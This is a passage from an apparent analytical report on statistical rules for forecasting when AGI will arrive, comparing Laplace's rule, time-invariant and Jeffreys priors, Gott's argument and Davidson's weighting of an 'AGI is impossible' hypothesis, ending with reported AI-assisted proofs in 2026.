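The condition that led to 1/λ is stricter than it needs to be. If the prior is proportional to λ^(a−1) for some positive a, changing the unit multiplies the whole density by a constant, and the constant cancels when the forecaster calculates the posterior. Every prior of this kind gives forecasts that don't depend on the unit. After S events, the chance of none in the next t is

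(1 + t/T)^(−(S+a)),

so a is the number of virtual successes. The 1/λ prior is the case a = 0 and the flat prior is a = 1.

In *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference*, Barentsen, Arlt and Fröhlich (2011) had to choose a value of a for meteor counts. Observers were already estimating the hourly rate by adding one to the number of meteors they saw and dividing by the corrected observing time, as a flat prior implies. The three researchers thought this probably overestimated the rate, because a flat prior treats an arbitrarily high rate as no less likely than a rate of zero. Adding nothing would probably underestimate it, since an observer who sees no meteors in five minutes shouldn't conclude that there are none. They settled on adding one half, so zero meteors in four hours gives an estimate of 0.125 per hour. For 70 years without AGI, the same method gives an estimated rate of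 one per 140 years, compared with one per 70 years under a flat prior.

The half comes from Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a rule for choosing priors that gave consistent results whether applied to the rate, the average wait or any other expression of the same unknown. His rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the data can distinguish neighboring values of the unknown. For the number of events in a fixed time T at rate λ, the Fisher information is T/λ, so the prior is proportional to 1/√λ.

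With no events on record, the chance of none in the next t is then (1 + t/T)^(−1/2). For AGI over the next 10 years, this is the square root of 70/80, or 93.5%, so the chance of arrival is 6.5%. The chance reaches 50% after 210 years, compared with 70 under the flat prior. Two forecasters who both avoid time units can therefore differ by a factor of nearly two in their 10-year forecasts, which is far more than the difference between using years and seconds. Only an arrival would narrow this ratio, because without one the flat prior gives about twice the chance that Jeffreys' does whenever the horizon is short compared with the record.

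Readers who look up "the Jeffreys prior" may find the wrong one. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) notes that both 1/λ and 1/√λ go back to Jeffreys. His rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which depends on the observer's plan. If the plan is to count events over a fixed period T, the information is T/λ and the prior is 1/√λ, but if the plan is to wait for the first event, the information is 1/λ² and the prior is 1/λ. AGI forecasters could describe themselves either way, so the rule doesn't settle which prior they should use, and the second description leads back to the prior that makes AGI impossible.

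### Gott's randomly timed observation

The same 12.5% follows from an argument that astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made, without reference to rates or priors, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed that nothing is special about the moment at which someone observes a thing, so that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifespan. There is then a 50% chance that it falls in the first half, in which case the thing will last at least as long again. In general, the chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y).

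Gott first used the method in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the wall's life, which implied a 50% chance that the wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

For AGI, the relevant lifespan is the period of trying without success, which has lasted 70 years so far. The chance that it lasts at least 10 more years is 1/(1 + 10/70), or 7/8. Gott usually quoted 95% ranges for the remaining time, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. That would put the arrival of AGI between 2028 and 4756.

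The ranges have mostly been correct in samples. Ord reports that 42 of the 44 Broadway plays running when the paper appeared had closed by 2016, all within Gott's range. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 world leaders then in power, with one case undecided.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that these tests show much less than they seem to. In any sample chosen without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give each member a 50% chance of doubling its age. Once the forecaster knows a member's age, the forecast depends on what they already believed about total lifespans, excluding lifespans shorter than that age.

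In 1999 Caves tested the point by offering Gott a bet. He listed 24 dogs owned by people in his university department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at 2:1 in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog a 50% chance of living that long. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, before any reached twice its 1999 age.

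Ord distinguishes between estimates that are too high as often as they are too low and estimates that are accurate, two properties that the dispute tends to conflate. If someone estimated every person's remaining years as equal to their present age, once in each year of their life, half the estimates would be too high and half too low. They would still be very inaccurate, far too low for children and far too high for the old.

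Ord and Caves disagree about the Bayesian version of Gott's argument. It starts with a density proportional to 1/x for the total lifespan x, which gives every order of magnitude equal weight. A random moment in a longer lifespan is less likely to fall at exactly the present age, so the density is multiplied by another 1/x. The result, 1/x², gives Gott's formula, T/(T + t). Ord accepts this but stresses that it depends on "knowing exactly nothing" else. Caves objects that the chance of finding something in progress is also proportional to its lifespan, and this factor of x cancels the second 1/x. On his account, a forecaster gets Gott's formula only if she starts with 1/x².

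Sevilla and Erdil remark in a footnote that the disputed step has the effect of a virtual success. Without it, a forecaster who starts with 1/x gets a posterior that never yields an arrival date, as with the 1/λ prior. Caves seems right to leave the step out for AGI, because researchers have been checking for AGI continuously since 1956 rather than first looking at a random moment. People also probably make more forecasts of AGI when they think it is close, which would make the present a special time.

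Caves would still use the formula where no time-scale is available, but he thinks that people can usually find one. When he wrote, the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series since 1908, and Gott's rule gave them even odds of going another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 teams has an equal chance every year, the probability of that is only 3.5%. Compared with this estimate, which uses a known time-scale, Gott's rule was much too pessimistic about the Cubs, and they won in 2016. The projects that Davidson compares with AGI suggest that the rule is too optimistic about when AGI will arrive.

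### Large earthquakes in Chile

Sevilla and Erdil apply their rule to earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above in Chile. Writing in mid-2022, they estimate the chance of at least one before the start of 2030, about seven and a half years later. For someone who knows only that the last one was seven years earlier, the rule gives 7.5/(7 + 7.5), or 51.7%.

They then use the last three earthquakes, in February 2010, April 2014 and September 2015, which give a record of about 12 years. The first doesn't count as an event because they started the record with it, so it was certain to be included. That leaves two events, and the chance of no large earthquake before 2030 is (12/19.5)², or 37.9% (they give 37.8%). Laplace's rule with monthly steps gives 24%.

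The gap between 24% and 37.8% arises mainly because Laplace's rule adds a virtual success and the time-invariant rule doesn't. Adding one to the time-invariant rule raises the exponent from 2 to 3 and lowers the answer to 23.3%. The remaining 0.7 percentage points come from rounding, since the monthly calculation uses a record of 148 months instead of 144. With 148 months, the time-invariant rule with a virtual success also gives 24.0%, so the monthly step has no visible effect. Sevilla and Erdil attribute the gap to the extra weight their prior gives to low rates, which is an equivalent explanation.

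Their summary table requires the virtual success. For a record chosen to begin with an event, it sets the exponent equal to the number of events including the first, so three earthquakes should give an exponent of 3. The forecast from a single earthquake follows the table, but the forecasts from three earthquakes and from all 14 since 1906 do not. For the 14, they use an exponent of 13. The figures below are the chances of no large earthquake before 2030.

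| Rule | Three earthquakes, since 2010 | Fourteen earthquakes, since 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant, no virtual success (as worked) | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| Time-invariant, one virtual success (as in their table) | 23.3% | 41.8% |
| Laplace's rule | 24.0% (monthly steps) | 39.5% (yearly steps) |

Sevilla and Erdil say the two rules should give similar results when there are three or more events. They do in the second row but not in the first. A virtual success matters less as real ones accumulate, and in the longer record it changes the answer by less than three percentage points.

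The unit has some effect on the forecast from the longer record. Monthly steps would give 41.6%, close to the time-invariant figure, whereas yearly steps give 39.5%. A small part of that difference comes from using a record of 115 years instead of 116.5. Large earthquakes came about once every nine years, so a year is a noticeable fraction of the usual gap between them. When the record contains events, the step has to be short compared with both the usual gap between events and the length of the record.

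### The start date as the only time-scale

With Laplace's rule, the forecaster supplies the length of the time step and the length of the record. The time-invariant rule needs no step, so only the length of the record sets the time-scale of the forecast. For AGI, that length depends on when she starts counting. The table gives the chance of AGI in the 10 years after 2026 for several start dates. The first three appeared earlier in this report. The year of GPT-3, 2020, is an illustration for readers who think serious attempts at AGI began with large language models.

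| Start date | Years without AGI | One virtual success | Half a virtual success (Jeffreys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 226 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 1956 | 70 | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| 2000 | 26 | 27.8% | 15.0% |
| 2020 | 6 | 62.5% | 38.8% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2020 multiplies the forecast by five. There may well be good reasons to expect AGI soon after 2020, but the rule doesn't use them. It gives 62.5% to anything people have been attempting for six years.

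The choice of time step also matters again when the start date is later. Counting in years from a 2020 start gives 58.8%, nearly four percentage points below the time-invariant figure.

The rule works worst when T is short compared with t, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it in that case. One month after the start in 1956, it would have given AGI a 99.2% chance of arriving within ten years. Jeffreys' prior, which halves the virtual success, would still have given 91%. Both probabilities approach 100% for any horizon as T approaches zero.

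Even under a rule that contains no time unit, forecasts over long horizons depend heavily on the prior. The chance of AGI in the 1,000 years after 2026 is 93% with one virtual success and 74% with half of one. Nobody has 1,000 years of data on AI research, so the difference comes entirely from how much weight each prior gives to very low rates.

Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule, like Laplace's, gives too high a chance of early success for events that people have good reason to think will take a long time. They recommend Davidson's approach for such events. If a company began work a year ago on a ship to carry passengers to another star, their rule gives it a 50% chance of success within the next year and a 91% chance within ten. It gives the same odds to a company that began building a bridge on the same day.

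They add that the rule is safe once the record is long enough to outweigh the prior. How long that takes depends on τ. Compared with a forecaster whose median wait is τ, the rule overstates the odds of the event by a factor of 1 + τ/T. If τ is 75 years, the median for Davidson's list of successful projects, then after 70 years the rule gives AGI about twice the odds it should. If τ is 299 years, the rule gives more than five times the odds it should after 70 years, and the excess would not fall to 10% until the record was 2,990 years long.

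Adding τ years to the record has the same effect as starting the count τ years earlier. To get Davidson's 2.6% from the time-invariant rule, a forecaster would have to treat 1657 as the first year of failure to build AGI.

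## Leaving room for the event never happening

Under Laplace's rule, Davidson's version of it and the time-invariant rule with a virtual success, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, because the chance of an unbroken run of failures falls toward zero as the run gets longer. After 70 failed years, Laplace's rule gives about a 1 in 14,000 chance of another million years without AGI. The uniform prior assigns zero probability to any single value of p, including p = 0, the value at which AGI never arrives.

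A forecaster who suspects that AGI is impossible therefore has to include a separate probability that it never happens. The time step then matters again, and a longer record without AGI increases the ratio between the per-year and per-second forecasts instead of shrinking it.

### Haldane's rule

People who wanted to apply Laplace's rule to general laws worried about the same defect. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked about 2 × 10^18 even numbers without finding an exception. Laplace's rule still gives about a 50% chance of an exception among the next 2 × 10^18, and it implies that an exception is certain to exist somewhere.

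By 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had argued that a general law needs a share of the prior to itself. The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a specific alternative to Laplace's rule in 1932. (The prior usually called Haldane's is a different one, the same as Jaynes's prior for yes-or-no trials.)

In the terms used here, Haldane gave a probability of 1/2 to "never", meaning that every trial fails, and 1/2 to Laplace's uniform prior. "Never" predicts N failures in a row with certainty, while Laplace's rule gives them a probability of 1/(N + 1). The failures therefore favor "never" by N + 1 to 1, and its probability rises to (N + 1)/(N + 2). The next trial can succeed only if "never" is false, which has a probability of 1/(N + 2), and in that case Laplace's rule gives it another 1/(N + 2). The chance of success on the next trial is

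1/(N + 2)².

After 70 years without AGI, the probability that it never happens is 98.6%. The chance of AGI in 2027 is 1 in 5,184, compared with 1 in 72 under Laplace's rule. The chance over the next 10 years is 0.17%.

Haldane considered a chance of this size more reasonable for an exception to a well-tested law. Even odds on "never" are harder to defend for a technology, especially one with a working example in the human brain. If the forecaster starts with a weight w on "never", the chance for the next trial becomes

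(1 − w)/((N + 2)(wN + 1)).

With w at 20%, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1 in 1,350. Haldane's paper has 1 in the numerator instead of 1 − w, which Wagenmakers and colleagues attribute to a typographical error. As printed, his formula gives an event a positive chance even when the forecaster is certain it will never happen (w = 1).

A single success rules out "never" and leaves only Laplace's rule, so allowing for "never" doesn't change the forecasts for earthquakes or pandemics, which have already happened. "Never" must mean that no trial succeeds, which is a stronger claim than a long-run success frequency of zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a law can fail a few times and still hold with a long-run frequency of 1. Similarly, AGI could arrive in one year of an endless series, and the long-run frequency would still be zero.

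For a 10-year forecast, though, "never" can include extremely long waits. A prior with a median wait of a million years would fit 70 years without AGI almost as well as a prior on which AGI never arrives. Davidson also uses "impossible" loosely, and raised the weight he gives it to cover the chance that AGI is so hard that a century of work would almost certainly fail.

### How the record changes the weights

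Davidson explains the update with a red button whose behavior was set by a coin toss. Each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if the coin landed heads, and a 1% chance if it landed tails. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability of heads falls from 50% to about 17%, because silence is much less likely after heads than after tails. The chance of a pop on the second press is then about 14%.

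He also shows that keeping the weights fixed leads to a contradiction. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a button that pops half the time and one that never pops. If they don't change the weights after each silent press, they give every press a 25% chance of a pop, and so give three silent presses in a row a 42% chance. But they also think there is a 50% chance that the button never pops, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%.

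For AGI, let L be the probability that a rule gave, at the start date, to the record that followed. "Never" gave that record a probability of 1, so its weight rises from w to

w/(w + (1 − w)L).

With one virtual success and a prior median wait of τ, L is τ/(T + τ). In the table, the probability that AGI never happens starts at 20% in 1956, and the other 80% is spread over time according to one of four priors. Three use Laplace's rule with different time steps, and the fourth is Davidson's central prior.

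| Prior | Chance it gave to 70 years without AGI | Weight on "never" after 70 years | Next 10 years, without "never" | Next 10 years, with "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, one-year step | 1/71 | 94.7% | 12.3% | 0.7% |
| Laplace, one-month step | 1/841 | 99.5% | 12.5% | 0.06% |
| Laplace, one-second step | About 1 in 2.2 billion | All but about 2 in a billion | 12.5% | About 2 in 10 billion |
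| 1/300 in the first year | 81% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

For the first row, 0.8 × 1/71 is about 0.011, so the probability of "never" is 0.2/0.211, or 94.7%. The remaining 5.3% is the weight on Laplace's rule. If AGI is possible, the rule's forecast is still 12.3%, but multiplying that by 5.3% gives an overall forecast of only 0.7%.

Adding "never" reverses the order of the forecasts. The priors that put AGI soonest now give it the lowest chance, because they assigned the lowest probability to the decades without AGI. Someone who in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within a second, if it was possible at all, should have concluded within minutes that it probably wasn't. Under the 1/300 prior, a long wait was likely, so 70 years of failure only slightly lower the probability that AGI is possible. Without "never" in the mixture, the per-second prior kept all its weight despite its bad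 prediction, because there was no alternative hypothesis to shift weight to.

Combining the two steps gives the chance of the event within the next t:

(1 − w)τt/((T + t + τ)(wT + τ)).

When τ is very short, the forecast is nearly proportional to τ, so cutting the step to a tenth cuts the forecast to about a tenth. When τ is very long, the forecast is low because the forecaster never expected the event soon. The forecast is highest between these extremes. If the forecaster assigns a 20% probability to "never", the highest forecast is 5.0%, at a median wait of about 33 years.

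The time-invariant rule is the limit of Laplace's rule as the step shrinks to zero, so in this mixture its forecast shrinks to zero too, however small the initial weight on "never" is. Using half a virtual success doesn't prevent this. A forecaster who chose the rule to avoid picking a time-scale therefore has to pick one if she admits any chance that AGI is impossible. If she fixes τ instead, with a median wait of 299 years, she gets 2.0% whether she counts in years, months or seconds.

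### How much weight on "never" is enough to matter

An initial weight on "never" far below 20% is enough to halve the forecast after 70 years. The weight needed is 1.4% with yearly steps, 0.12% with monthly steps, and about 1 in 2.2 billion with one-second steps. Someone who counted in seconds and in 1956 gave a one-in-a-million chance that AGI was impossible would now put that chance at 99.95%.

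The date at which a forecaster gives "never" 20% therefore matters a great deal. Davidson says that the initial weights must not reflect the failures since 1956, because the update will count those. If she gives "never" 20% today, she has already considered the record and should not update again. She should multiply her forecast by 0.8, which gives 9.9% with yearly steps, compared with 0.7% if she gave "never" 20% in 1956. But to reach 20% today with that prior, she would have had to give "never" about 0.35% in 1956. With the 1/300 prior the date hardly matters, since the two forecasts are 2.1% and 2.0%.

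Davidson suggests keeping the initial weight on "never" fairly small for AGI because most experts think it is feasible in principle, and because humans show that general intelligence can exist. He would put more initial weight on "never" for turning lead into gold.

Adding "never" can also justify a higher first-trial probability. Suppose the forecaster chose 1/300 because she gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within its first century. If she gives "never" a 20% chance but keeps the 25%, then AGI must have about a 31% chance of arriving within that century if it is possible at all. That requires a first-trial probability of about 1/221, and the forecast for the next 10 years is 2.5%, almost back to the original 2.6%.

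A later start date reduces the effect because there are fewer failures to count as evidence for "never". If the count starts in 2020 and Laplace's rule is applied in yearly steps, an initial 20% probability of "never" rises only to 64% by the end of 2026, and the forecast is 21%. But the choice of step matters just as much. Monthly steps lower the forecast to 3.2%, whereas yearly and monthly steps both give about 60% when "never" is left out.

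### Davidson's comparison with Laplace's rule

Davidson gave an example of this reversal in his forum exchange with Sempere. He started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule with yearly steps, counting failures to the end of 2020. He said the probability that AGI is impossible would rise to 92%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be 1.6%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the probability that AGI is impossible would rise only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be 6.3%.

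The figures for 1/100 are right, but those for Laplace's rule are slightly off. Under that rule, the probability of 64 failures is 1/65, so the weight on "impossible" should be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/65), or 94%, and the forecast should be 1.1%. His figures would be correct if the initial weight were 15%, though nothing in the comment suggests he used that weight. His conclusion holds either way, and the corrected figures strengthen the contrast.

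Davidson's full report repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities. The weight on "impossible" starts at 20% and by the end of 2020 reaches 23% with 1/300, 37% with 1/50, 52% with 1/20 and 67% with 1/10. He finds the largest of these increases implausible, since 64 years of failure don't seem enough to make anyone that pessimistic. He takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. A forecaster can also test a choice of τ by asking how much a few decades without success should raise her probability that a project is impossible.

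He concludes that assigning a 20% probability to "impossible" brings the forecast for 2036 into a range of 3% to 10%, "no matter how large your first-trial probability". The highest first-trial probability in his table is 1/10, which gives 5.9%. His own figures show that Laplace's value of 1/2 is an exception, and shorter time steps would bring the forecast arbitrarily close to zero.

### Weighting several rules

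Besides "never," the most skeptical rule, Davidson includes rules with different first-trial probabilities and different definitions of a trial, and reweights them all in the same way. If he starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100, the failures through the end of 2020 reduce the weight on 1/10 to 17%. This reweighting lowers the forecast for 2036 from 13% to 10%. With 1/100 and 1/1,000, it lowers the forecast less, from 5.2% to 4.4%.

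Laplace's rule does badly in any such mixture. If a forecaster in 1956 had given equal weight to Laplace's rule with yearly steps and to the 1/300 prior, the weight on Laplace's rule would have fallen to 1.7% after 70 years without AGI. Her forecast for the next decade would be 2.8%, compared with 7.5% from a plain average of the two forecasts. Mixing only versions of Laplace's rule with different time steps barely changes the forecast. The yearly version takes nearly all the weight from the per-second version, but both give about 12% for the next decade.

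For his overall estimates, Davidson combined the three ways of counting opportunity with some weight on AGI being impossible. These are his initial weights and the results after updating on failures to the end of 2020:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the first calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
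| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |

He rounds the central result to 8%. The columns also differ in their start dates and in their assumed growth rates for research and computing power. The high case puts 80% of the weight on a late start, which removes most of the penalty for expecting AGI early.

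The update changes the weights only slightly in these estimates. In the low case, the record had a probability of 94% under the rule for calendar years and 90% under the rule for researcher-years, so the weights barely changed. In the central case, his probabilities for the separate rules imply that the weight on "impossible" rises from 10% to only about 13%. He had already got 8% from a simple average of the three counts, with no weight on "impossible". The central figure therefore depends mostly on the initial weights, which he says he set by intuition.

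Updating the weights matters more for aggressive rules. Davidson gave equal initial weight to the 1/300 calendar-year rule and his most optimistic conversion from research to computing power. By the end of 2020, the conversion's weight had fallen from 50% to 23%. The combined forecast was 8.3%, compared with 13% under fixed weights.

### Halpern's objection to a single number

Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report, thought the central estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but he objected to using a single number at all. Someone might assign heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin they know is fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, but they would be much more confident in the figure for the fair coin. Davidson's method starts with several weighted probability distributions and averages them, which discards information about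 how much they disagree.

Two forecasters can give the same probability and still respond differently to new evidence. A forecaster who uses yearly steps and puts 20% on "never", as in the mixtures above, gives AGI a 0.7% chance of arriving in the next decade. So does one who is sure that AGI is possible but started with a median wait of about 1,440 years. If someone proved tomorrow that AGI was possible, the first forecaster would raise the chance to 12.3%, while the second would leave it at 0.7%.

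Halpern would keep the whole set of distributions, update their weights as evidence arrives, and use them directly to make decisions. His preferred rule is based on regret, which is how much worse an action turns out, according to one distribution, than the best action available. The rule multiplies each regret by that distribution's weight and picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. As the evidence comes to favor one distribution, the choice approaches the one that maximizes expected utility.

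Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis. He agreed that averaging is appropriate only for someone who wants to maximize expected utility. But comparing decision rules would have required listing possible actions and their value for each date at which AGI might arrive, which would have made the project much more ambitious.

Halpern worked through a small example. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Four of five equally weighted distributions put AGI far and one puts it near. The expected value of investing is 3/5, so someone maximizing expected utility doesn't invest. The largest regret from investing is 1 and the largest from not investing is 2, so his rule recommends investing.

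Davidson's reply doesn't show that the single number describes what the forecaster believes, but Halpern's proposal doesn't solve the problem of the time step either. In the example, investing remains the better choice under Halpern's rule only while the distribution that puts AGI near has at least half the weight of each of the others. If that distribution came from Laplace's rule and started with the same weight as "never", then after 70 years without AGI it would have 1/71 of the weight of "never" with yearly steps, and about one 2.2-billionth with one-second steps.

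## When the chance per year is not constant, and how the forecasts have fared

Under the rules so far, AGI was as likely to arrive in 1957 as in 2026, or every equal increase in research or computing power was equally likely to produce it. If the yearly chance has been rising, an early year without AGI is weaker evidence about the next decade than a recent one. A forecaster who gives both the same weight will underestimate the chance of AGI.

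### A rate that doubles halfway through the record

Suppose AGI had an unknown rate λ from 1957 to 1991, the first 35 years of the record, and has had twice that rate ever since. The chance of getting through the whole record without AGI is e^(−35λ) × e^(−70λ), or e^(−105λ), the same as for 105 years at the old rate. The 10 years to the end of 2036 count as 20. If the prior median wait, τ, is one year at the old rate, the formula t/(T + t + τ) gives

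20/(105 + 20 + 1) = 15.9%.

It gave 12.3% with a constant rate. If τ is 299 years, the doubling raises the forecast from 2.6% to 4.7%. Neither forecast doubles, because each year since 1992 also counts as two failures.

The forecast also depends on when the rate changes. With a τ of one year, it is 12.4% if the rate doubled at the start of the record and 22% if it doubles on the first day of 2027, in which case all 70 failures come from the slower period.

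A changing rate is a good reason for the forecaster to use short steps. If she had divided the record into decades, the doubling would fall in the middle of the fourth one, 1987 to 1996. Treating that whole decade as slow gives a forecast of 16.5%, and treating it as fast gives 15.3%. Yearly steps avoid this error because the change falls between two of them. If the rate grows smoothly and doubles every ten years, it rises by about 7% within a year, so a yearly step is still a fair approximation but a ten-year step is not. Steps of a second would also work if she kept τ the same, but she can't do that under Laplace's rule.

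Smooth growth in the rate also limits how much evidence a long record can provide. If the rate doubles every ten years, the years of failure since 1956 count as only about 14 years at today's rate, and another thousand years of earlier failures would add almost nothing. The next ten years also count as about 14 years at today's rate, so with a negligible τ, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 50%.

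A record with no successes fits a low constant rate as well as it fits a rate that started near zero and is now climbing, so a forecaster needs something other than that record to estimate how the rate has changed. One way is to count research effort instead of time.

### AGI as several breakthroughs

One reason to expect a rising chance is that AGI may require several separate achievements, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting. Davidson modeled this in two ways. In his first model, the parts can be completed in any order, each has its own prior, and success with one tells the forecaster nothing about the others. If there are k parts, each with a median wait of τₖ, the chance that all of them are complete within a time t of the start is

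(t/(t + τₖ))^k.

To compare this with the simple model, Davidson kept the chance of AGI in the first century the same, at about 25% for a first-year chance of 1 in 300. With two parts, each must then have a 50% chance within the century, so τₖ is about 100 years. The chance of AGI in the first year drops from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 10,000, and later years make up the difference. He finds this more intuitive than the simple model, in which AGI was more likely in 1957 than in 1970.

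The yearly chances in the two models differ by less than a factor of two after about 35 years. Davidson's forecast for 2021 to 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. The same calculation for the 10 years after 2026 gives 2.6%, 3.4% and 4.5%.

His second model requires the parts to be completed in order, with at most one finished per trial. It has no convenient formula, so he simulated it. With ten parts, the yearly chance of AGI stays below that of the simple model for about 50 years, then overtakes it and stays within a factor of about two. The trial length also limits how early AGI can arrive, because ten parts need at least ten trials, which take ten years if a trial is a year and ten seconds if it is a second.

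Much of this agreement follows from Davidson's assumptions, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. He fixed the chance for the first century in advance and assumed that at least one part is still missing, without saying how many. The second assumption matters in the two-part model, where the forecast for the next decade would rise from 3.4% to 5.6% if the forecaster learned that one part was already complete, and fall to 0.3% if she learned that neither was. Davidson left judgments about how many parts are complete out of his main analysis because they depend on controversial claims about the state of AI research.

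Halpern, the reviewer who objected to using a single number, also criticized how the method handles change. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, he wrote, the forecaster will have to recalculate the parameters after each one. Davidson had considered sequences, but Halpern thought they deserved more attention. He added that counting trials would not reveal some events, such as the election of a government hostile to AI research or a pre-emptive attack on a country that seemed close to AGI. Davidson agreed that he had probably left out "unknown unknowns" and said that readers should treat his results as one perspective among several.

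Halpern's point about breakthroughs seems right, and the two-part example supports it. The sequential models show what forecast to expect from someone before they look at what AI can do, but they are a poor guide afterwards.

### When failures raise the chance

In all these models, the yearly chance eventually falls as failures accumulate. In other models it can keep rising, if the forecaster believes the effort AGI could need has a limit. One example is among the three biological estimates Davidson averaged into his figure for computing power. It runs from two weeks of a human brain's computation, about 10^21 operations, to the total computation of animal evolution, about 10^41. He spread an 80% chance of AGI evenly over the 20 factors of ten between them and kept 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more.

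Each factor of ten starts with a 4% chance. By 2020 the largest training run had covered about 2.7 of them without producing AGI, which raised the chance for the next one to 4/89, or 4.5%. After 15 failures, it would be 4/40, or 10%. Under Laplace's rule, failure shows that the task is harder than the forecaster thought. Here it also rules out places where the answer might have been, as when someone searches a house for lost keys room by room.

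Davidson's forecast for 2036 using this model was 15% if the largest run cost $100 million and 29% if it cost $100 billion. He thinks the model suits people who are very confident that evolution's total would be enough. Anyone less confident would have to put more than 20% of the probability beyond the upper limit, and the chance would then rise more slowly.

### A test on 206 mathematical conjectures

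The years since Davidson's report provide little evidence for choosing between these forecasts. Laplace's rule with yearly steps gave a 91.5% chance that 2021 to 2026 would pass without AGI, and Davidson's 1/300 prior gave 98.4%. Six years without AGI therefore favor his prior by a factor of only 1.07. A proper test would need forecasts of many possible events, some of which happened.

In January 2023, Sempere set up a test of Laplace's rule on mathematical conjectures in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*. The dataset, which he had archived two months earlier in *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere 2022), comes from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022. He dropped problems that had neither a full article nor a long enough section in another one, because their dates were too hard to find, and skipped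 most conjectures about primes. Where several problems were equivalent, he kept the oldest version. That left 206 conjectures, each with the exact or approximate year it was proposed.

The forecast for each conjecture depends only on its age. Sempere applied Laplace's rule with a year as the trial and then drew random samples to estimate how many of the 206 mathematicians would settle:

| Period | 90% range | 98% range |
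|---|---|---|
| Three years | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
| Five years | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| Ten years | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

If the true number fell outside the 99% range, he would become more skeptical of using the rule in arbitrary fields. He would then check whether using the time-invariant version or adding virtual trials could fix the rule.

The experiment can't show whether it is better to count in years or months, because the difference between them is too small. For a 20-year-old conjecture, the chance for the next year is 4.5% counting in years and 4.7% counting in months. The middle of the three-year range, 11 out of 206, is what the rule gives for conjectures about 50 years old, and at that age the difference is even smaller. Switching to months would probably raise the expected total by less than one conjecture, while the 90% range is ten conjectures wide.

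It can test Davidson's complaint that the rule is too optimistic. At the yearly chance of 1/170 that AI Impacts found, mathematicians would settle between three and four of the 206 in three years and six in five years. Both counts are below the rule's 98% ranges, so five years should be long enough to clearly distinguish the rule from a yearly chance of 1/170.

The three-year mark had passed by January 2026, but Sempere does not seem to have published a count. He had also suggested a quicker test, checking how many problems on Wikipedia's list from 2015 had since been solved. He didn't do it because it would take a long time and he was "pretty fed up" after compiling the first dataset.

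A commenter raised a more serious problem. The chances of solving different conjectures probably rise and fall together, so the experiment is closer to a single observation than to 206. Sempere agreed, though he still expected to learn something from it. His ranges are about as wide as they would be if the conjectures were independent, so a change that affected all of mathematics at once could push the total well outside them.

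### AI proofs in 2026

Such a change may have arrived. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model to find a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in September OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

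On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result.

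At the end of 2025, Laplace's rule with yearly steps gave the Jacobian conjecture a 1/88 chance of being settled in 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis a 1/168 chance. It would be unfair to count these two against the rule, since they are in the news because somebody solved them. Sempere avoided this selection bias by choosing his list in advance.

The rule is harder to reconcile with the fact that all these results have the same cause. The 166 failed years before 2026 show how hard the Riemann hypothesis was for mathematicians working without such models, but they are much weaker evidence about how hard it was for Alpöge and Claude.

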